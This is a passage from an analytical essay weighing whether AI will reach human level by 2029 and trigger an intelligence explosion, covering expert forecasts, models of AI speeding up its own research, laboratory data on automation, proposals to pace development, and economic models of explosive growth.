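The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2029 must be lower.

The Metaculus criteria are much less demanding. A "general" AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and have general robotic skills, among other things, but Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the criteria, notes that a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test. No one has to sell the system or run it cheaply. The Metaculus date has also moved quickly. When Barnett (2020) posed the question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, general AI was a distant prospect. By October 2025 the estimate was October 2033, and by July 2026 it was November 2030.

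The definition alone can also change the forecast date. Metaculus users expect "weakly general" AI about three years before "general" AI. Definitions must also explain some of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the LEAP experts, since a machine that passes a set of tests once may be far from doing every office job well and cheaply.

But differing definitions can't explain the whole gap between forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That requires at least as much skill as LEAP's definition, but Patel's date is twenty years earlier. He changed his mind during 2026, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, most of which came after the LEAP survey closed.

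The researcher Ege Erdil had seen the same results and was less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Much of this disagreement is about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research, which would bring the later milestones close together.

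In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected full automation of coding in 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to follow about one year later, and Lifland about two. If either is right, human-level AI would arrive between full automation of coding and superintelligence, most likely just after Kurzweil's 2029 deadline.

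Human-level AI by 2029 is plausible under Kurzweil's 2024 definition, which is looser than LEAP's but broader than a set of tests, though his date is probably a little early. Forecasts of the chance that AI will meet the more demanding standards by then range from well under 20% to somewhat above 50%, and the median Metaculus forecast is slightly later than 2029.

### How well have recent forecasters done?

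Forecasters' dates for human-level AI may be too late if they have been underestimating recent progress. Todd, a writer on AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise within six months takes six to eighteen months to arrive.

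Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

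The LEAP panel had a similar surprise while its survey was still open. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Most forecasts expected much slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

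Progress varied widely around the overall pace. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The AI Futures Project was grading its own work, and averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. Todd's range of 70–90% comes from an update by the same group, so it is not an independent check.

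Progress was faster than most forecasters expected and slower than the boldest scenario. At 65% of that scenario's pace, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would shift that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kurzweil's date falls within the later period. But they mostly graded benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and the later stages of the scenario are still untested.

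Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but not its economic effects so far. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Human-level AI is therefore more likely to arrive ahead of the usual forecasts if it is defined by tests than by the ability to do people's jobs. LEAP's definition requires AI to do people's jobs, so recent surprises on benchmarks are a reason to bring its 2050 date forward, but by less than the mathematics results alone would suggest.

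## Could AI speed up its own development?

If AI speeds up AI research, superintelligence could follow human-level AI within a year or two, and the sixteen years Kurzweil predicts between human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045 would be far too long. If it doesn't, progress will keep depending on how quickly companies can add money, chips and staff.

I. J. Good, who named the intelligence explosion in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which now looks like a very good guess. He did worse on the date. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes his view that someone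 would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century. Good also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### Three premises and their critics

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument step by step, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails:

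1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
2. Once it exists, AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades.
3. Once that exists, superintelligence will follow, again within decades.

Each of Chalmers's premises assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to build others. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them. He chose long periods to keep the argument cautious. He himself would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, and he put its chance before 2100 at over one-half.

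Chalmers's case for human-level AI is that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers could in principle imitate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose rejected versions of this claim. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus and Penrose still allow the brain to be a mechanism, so some artificial mechanism might match it. Searle doubted that intelligent behavior shows a machine has a mind, but a machine without a mind could still transform the world.

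The move from human-level to superhuman AI depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since there is no obvious way to improve it so that it produces more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. He thinks machine learning is extendible, and that people would soon improve the algorithm that produced a human-level AI.

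Walsh quotes and rejects that claim. He expects superhuman AI, but thinks people may have to do much of the painful programming themselves. The table pairs his six objections with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

| Walsh's objection | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|
| Speed is not intelligence, and a faster-thinking dog still won't play chess | Nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years |
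| Human intelligence is not a special threshold | It may be, because a person with unlimited time and paper could compute whatever a computer can |
| Skill at a task is not skill at improving oneself | A machine better than people at everything would be better at AI research too |
| Improvements bring diminishing returns | Some sums of ever-smaller steps still grow without limit |
| Physics and complexity may limit intelligence | The limits may be too distant to matter |
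| No computer can solve some problems | Superintelligence doesn't require solving them |

Walsh considers the objection about self-improvement one of the strongest, and Yampolskiy thinks it is probably the strongest of the six, because nobody knows whether further improvements exist to be found. In 2016 Walsh pointed out that neural networks had become better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. That example is weaker now that language models write code and run experiments, which is much of what AI researchers do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems have beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem and can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. AI can clearly help to improve AI, so the dispute is now about how much it helps.

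The threshold objection is weak. Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion need not start at the human level, since any system able to improve itself sufficiently could begin one.

Diminishing returns are a bigger problem because they threaten the step to superintelligence. That step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument. In its defence he offers one example, which can't establish a general law: Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet he could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance.

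Yampolskiy correctly replies that a sum can grow without limit even as its terms shrink, but this doesn't show that AI would improve explosively. His example, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. An AI that improved in this way would never stop improving, but it would improve too slowly for anyone to notice an explosion.

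### Faster minds or cleverer ones

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a different argument from Good's, based on machines becoming faster rather than cleverer. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the design work. After the first doubling, they do two years' worth of design in one year, so the second doubling takes only a year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and the whole infinite series takes four years, including the two years for the first doubling.

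Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a thought experiment to show the difference between speeding up and becoming more intelligent. If the inhabitants of a simulated society and their surroundings sped up by the same amount, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Outsiders would see events inside pass too quickly to follow, but the inhabitants would be no more intelligent than before.

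If minds speed up but the world around them doesn't, they can think longer about each observation, but they receive less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would face this problem while waiting for an experiment to finish.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never loses, and a perfect strategy exists for chess too, though no computer could search through the whole game. He and his colleague Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A theoretical agent gets the highest possible score on that measure, but no real computer can run it. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the maximum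 but says he can't rule it out.

A Singularity-scale transition could happen even if there is a limit to how intelligent machines can become. Machines no cleverer than good human researchers could still do most of the world's thinking if they were fast, cheap and numerous enough.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Economists can turn the dispute about diminishing returns into a number. Let S be the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given chip, and let R be research effort. A standard equation for research then gives the speed of progress:

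dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to extra effort and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with S makes the percentage growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1.

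When β is 1, the equation becomes dS/dt = kS^r, which is Ord's rule for hyperbolic growth when r is greater than 1. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, which is about 13% less time at r = 1.2 and about 15% more at r = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Second doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | All later doublings |
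|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 20 years | 101 years | Never finish |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | Never finish |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | Finish within 7.7 years |

No real software will become infinitely good, so some limit would end the process before year 7.7. But the table shows why researchers argue over small differences in r. A millionfold improvement takes seven years when r is 1.2 and a century when r is 0.8, although the two cases look similar for the first year or two.

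### Estimates on both sides of 1

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, which means that each doubling of research effort makes software about 2.1 times as efficient.

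*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the idea to several kinds of AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, did the same. Erdil and colleagues (2024) applied it to chess programs.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
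| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Several estimates pooled | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the data don't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Ho and Whitfill add that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect, so they call for experiments.

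Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's central values that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But the time depends heavily on r. In the simple model, with β at 1 and a first doubling in nine months, a tenfold speed-up takes about 1.5 years at r = 1.9 but more than five years at r = 1.2.

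In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden also estimated about a 60% chance that a software-only explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. One reader objected that half the inputs for the initial acceleration were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal model would make guesses look like evidence. The objection is fair, and the percentages are best read as the opinion of people who have thought carefully about the question.

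Tadepalli doubts the model itself, because it treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore argues that an explosion would require AI to become efficient enough to supply more and more research labour, and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't limit progress.

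Tadepalli measures how quickly AI takes over tasks by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still required people. Efficiency looks like the tighter constraint. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

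### Experiments need chips

An AI researcher may think of a better training method in seconds, but testing it requires training a model on chips, which better software can't create. Leading laboratories also added chips quickly during the years when researchers measured software progress. If the extra chips produced part of that progress, all the estimates of r in the table are too high for research labour alone.

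How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for running fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main analysis, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, so a laboratory with millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on the chips it already had. But if progress requires experiments as large as the biggest training runs, they found that a shortage of chips could hold AI back.

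Nobody outside the companies knows which description is more accurate. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, which favours the view that research effort can substitute for more chips. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would miss some of those gains. Epoch AI also thinks better data may explain most software progress, and considers some estimates in earlier analyses too conservative.

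Training time is another constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more, however quickly AI plans the next one. Laboratories can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of starting again, but it is unclear how far that can go. Large numbers of automated researchers would also have to divide their work and combine the results. In a July 2026 report included in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that this need to coordinate could cap progress even with millions of automated researchers.

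A period of faster progress is therefore more plausible than a runaway. AI could double or triple the pace of research just by doing a large share of the work. A runaway would also require r to stay above 1 through many doublings, without experiments, training time or coordination becoming the main constraint.

### Signs from inside the laboratories

Chan and colleagues, who include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, collected the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

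Those changes are remarkable, but they imply smaller gains in speed than they might seem to. If coding takes half the time of a research project, AI that codes ten times as fast shortens the project by 45%, and AI that codes instantly shortens it by 50%. Similarly, if AI did 26% of all the work without taking any human time, and people spread their freed time over the other 74%, output would rise by about a third.

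Controlled experiments have found modest effects, at least for earlier tools. In 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and could use AI on a randomly chosen portion of the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect.

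METR thought the follow-up probably understated the gain. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks where AI would have helped most. The tools it tested were also older than the models of late 2026. Still, programmers in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a good reason to distrust company surveys in which staff estimate the time AI saves them.

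Google DeepMind looked at its overall rate of progress instead. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

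A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree. In an interview reported by The News International in November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. Ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to maintain a steady rate of progress. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor, without speeding up progress. But an intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate, and a measured index is better evidence about whether that is happening than a remark in an interview. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

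### Slowing down on purpose

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation, since people might not want one or might actively stop it. Hutter agreed that people not wanting one was the most likely obstacle, but did not think it very likely.

In 2026 some of the people building the most advanced AI asked for ways to slow its development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law for leading laboratories that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.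 The law would also let governments block risky training and make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would have little effect at first but a large one later. In the example of r = 1.2 with a first doubling in one year, if each new model doubled the quality of the software, a 90-day wait would add about a quarter to the first cycle. From the twelfth doubling onwards, the wait would last longer than the research. Even if research took no time, quality could double only about four times a year, which is a sixteenfold increase. That growth would still be extremely fast, but it would be exponential, so an endless series of doublings would no longer fit into a finite time. Much would also depend on how a law defined "much stronger", since a laboratory might take many small steps to avoid the wait.

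Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Amodei's company could pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than a small newcomer could. But the plan covers only leading laboratories, and a wait holds back whoever has the strongest model, so it could also help competitors catch up.

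Chan and colleagues support developing ways to pace automated research, but they also warn that a government could misuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delay would postpone benefits such as new medical treatments.

International competition may be the hardest problem. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would be more likely to build it first. A pacing agreement would have to overcome the same fear, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to check that other countries comply. Without such checks, a laboratory that waits 90 days can't know whether its foreign rivals are waiting too.

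## Could the economy grow that fast?

A Singularity-scale transition requires machines to do most of the world's productive work, such as growing food, building houses and caring for the sick, and faster AI research would not by itself bring that about. If machines did most of this work, output would probably grow much faster than it does now. One argument that this could happen within decades is that growth has sped up before. *Eureka all day long* (2025) reports that world output grew by 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, by 0.5% a year from then until 1820, and by an average of 2.8% a year in the twentieth century.

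### The doomsday of November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. With t as the year, their formula is:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, so the formula gives an infinite population. They called this moment doomsday and put it on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

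The exact day was mostly a joke, but the formula rests on a serious idea. Crowding slows the growth of most species. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers assumed that a larger human population would feed itself better and grow at a higher percentage rate, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
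| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* plots newer data, which leave the curve around 2000. The growth rate had already diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula has it rising from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but the actual rate peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and then fell.

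*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. That is a poor explanation, since birth rates fell first in rich countries with plenty of food. Parents there had more schooling and better contraception, and fewer of their children died young. They chose smaller families, so extra wealth no longer led to more people.

The date passed three weeks ago with about 8.3 billion people alive. The curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, so even a long fit doesn't make a curve safe to extend. Refitting it to newer data doesn't fix this. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* used data up to 2023, found hyperbolic growth from about 1700 and got a new singularity year of 2030. A hyperbola with that date implies population growth of about 25% a year at the start of 2026, but the real figure is below 1%.

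More people produced more ideas, more ideas raised output, and higher output led to more people. This feedback failed at the last step, when higher output stopped leading to more people, so the failure does not show that larger populations stop having more ideas.

### More people, more inventions

The economist Michael Kremer turned this feedback into a growth model in 1993. Each person has a small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. For most of history, people used the extra food from better technology to raise more children, until food per person fell back to subsistence level. Together, these assumptions imply that a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

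Kremer also tested his model against a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had started with the most land and people, had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. This is the order his model predicts, though four regions are a small sample.

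Robin Hanson, another economist, divided the same history into separate periods of exponential growth. By his estimates, output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. If a third jump in the growth rate were as large as either of the first two, output would double every three weeks to three months. But two jumps are weak evidence that a third will happen, and they give no indication of when.

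### If output could buy workers

Raising a worker takes about twenty years, and rich countries no longer turn higher income into more children. AI could remove both obstacles, because a company can turn income into chips and robots within months or years. If those machines can do what workers do, the old feedback returns, with more output paying for more machines, which produce still more output and ideas.

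Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth, but measure it from the previous peak in world output. Their main argument uses a standard model in which output equals A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, which now includes machine workers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns. For those returns they use 0.32, an estimate from work on the American economy. This number plays the same role as r in the model of AI research.

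A value of 0.32 is far too low for research to accelerate by itself. But machines add to production as well as to research, so growth in the whole economy accelerates if β plus 0.32 is greater than 1. This holds for any β above 0.68, so growth can accelerate even if doubling the machines falls well short of doubling output.

Erdil and Besiroglu also tried a model with no technological progress. In it, annual growth passes 30% if an AI worker is cheap enough compared with what the economy saves. They assumed that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that AI software is as efficient as a brain. At 2023 chip prices, a machine worker would then cost about $15,000, and an economy that saved a fifth of its income would grow explosively. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, which was Kurzweil's figure in 2005, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save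 all its income to grow that fast. They assume chip prices fall tenfold about every eight years. Their estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which many jobs would need.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They say Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report revived the subject, tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if AI becomes advanced enough. Both figures would be lower for the next forty years.

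Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the process of building AI to a growth model of this kind. Investment buys chips and research, which together determine how many tasks AI can do. Automated tasks raise output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI can do 50–70% of them. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain, displaced workers could not change jobs, and AI companies captured only part of the value of their research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

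GATE also predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely, and put the ideal investment in AI for 2025 alone at $25 trillion. Either investors are making a huge mistake by spending far less, or the model leaves out something they can see. The model doesn't separately account for robotics or for how slowly companies adopt new tools. It is therefore good evidence that the feedback could be powerful, but a poor guide to when it would start.

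### What the percentages mean

Growth rates hide how large these claims are. The table shows how much output would grow if each rate held for the whole period.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | 7 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | 268 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 36,000 times |

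A few years of 30% growth would be enough to transform the world, so the case for explosive growth doesn't depend on the most extreme projections. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest that forecasters first ask how much richer people will be in fifteen years and then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. They think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and that anything above 10% is extremely unlikely.

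The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they doubt that economic output will do the same. They argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the goods that AI makes cheap, buyers and investors with enough money, no ruinous AI-driven cyberattacks, and AI that automates research. But these conditions are not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also make fast automation elsewhere more likely.

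In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often achieved double-digit growth. But they were copying technology invented elsewhere, and the leading economies would have no one to copy.

### The tasks that stay slow

A Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did in his day. Factories have become much more productive since then, so their goods have become cheap, while musicians' pay has had to keep up with wages elsewhere. Work whose productivity rises slowly therefore takes a growing share of spending and holds back the growth of the whole economy. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

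In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example that the computing power on a desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

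A simple model shows how much the last few unautomated tasks can limit output. Suppose output requires many equally important tasks that substitute poorly for one another, and AI does some of them in unlimited amounts. The table assumes bottlenecks as strong as those in one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples.

| Tasks automated | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
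|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Computers could therefore improve enormously with little effect on output if they did only a small share of the work. The same arithmetic gives huge gains when AI does nearly everything. But it assumes unlimited AI, which no economy has, so the lower rows overstate what automation would achieve at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

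In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American history to try to estimate how soon economies might reach the lower rows. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

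They then ran the model forwards. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. They call this explosion slow, yet 2060 falls within the forty years ending in 2066. They also acknowledge that the figures are shaky. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

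Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over growth to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. But GATE also includes bottlenecks and still produces explosive growth, because AI takes over tasks much sooner in it. Timing is also the main difference in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider, while the blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because he or she expects automation to come earlier than they allow. So the disagreement is largely about the speed of automation, and history is a weak guide to that if AI comes to do most of the inventing.

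Jones accepts that weak links only delay the gains, and he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. After finishing the article he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which gives him a stake in the subject, though his published view is more cautious than his employer's. Korinek, Jones and colleagues have since modelled the years to 2030 for Anthropic's research institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

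### Would the statistics show it coming?

William Nordhaus, a Nobel prize-winning economist, proposed tests for whether what he called an economic singularity is approaching. If information technology can replace ordinary labour and materials, its share of the economy should rise as it gets cheaper, capital should earn a growing share of income, and productivity should grow faster. In a 2021 paper he applied seven such tests, mostly to American data, and five showed no sign of an approaching singularity. The other two, including capital's rising share of income, did point towards one, but the trends were so slow that it would be about a century away.

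His data end before capable language models arrived, and a tipping point could come with little warning. In the simple model of bottlenecks above, automating 50% of tasks instead of 2% raises output between two and four times, and most of the gain comes after that point. A test that extrapolates from past trends will miss this later gain if automation suddenly spreads. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them, and an explosion would eventually have to show up in the results.

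The economy has not grown that fast yet. World output is growing at about 3% a year and American output at about 2%. American labour productivity has recently risen by between 2% and 3% a year, which is faster than in the 2010s but no faster than in the internet boom around 2000. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* credits AI with the faster growth, partly because programmers are astonished at how much code they can now produce, but that is evidence about programming rather than the wider economy. One or two years of faster productivity growth could equally come from new equipment or from firms shedding their least productive work.

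Output may also be the wrong measure, because part of a Singularity-scale transition could happen without explosive economic growth. Statisticians weight goods by what people pay for them, so work that AI makes nearly free soon counts for little in measured output. Machines could do most of the world's mental work while measured growth stayed below 10% a year, with people spending their money on land, care and companionship.

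### Cheaper computing, but for what?

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, made a related argument about Kurzweil's book. If computing keeps getting cheaper, computers might go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would then improve at the pace of computing.

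Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computation halves ten times, total spending on it quadruples with an elasticity of 1.2 but falls to a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8. Computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a condition Quiggin calls a knife-edge. It has stayed roughly there for decades.

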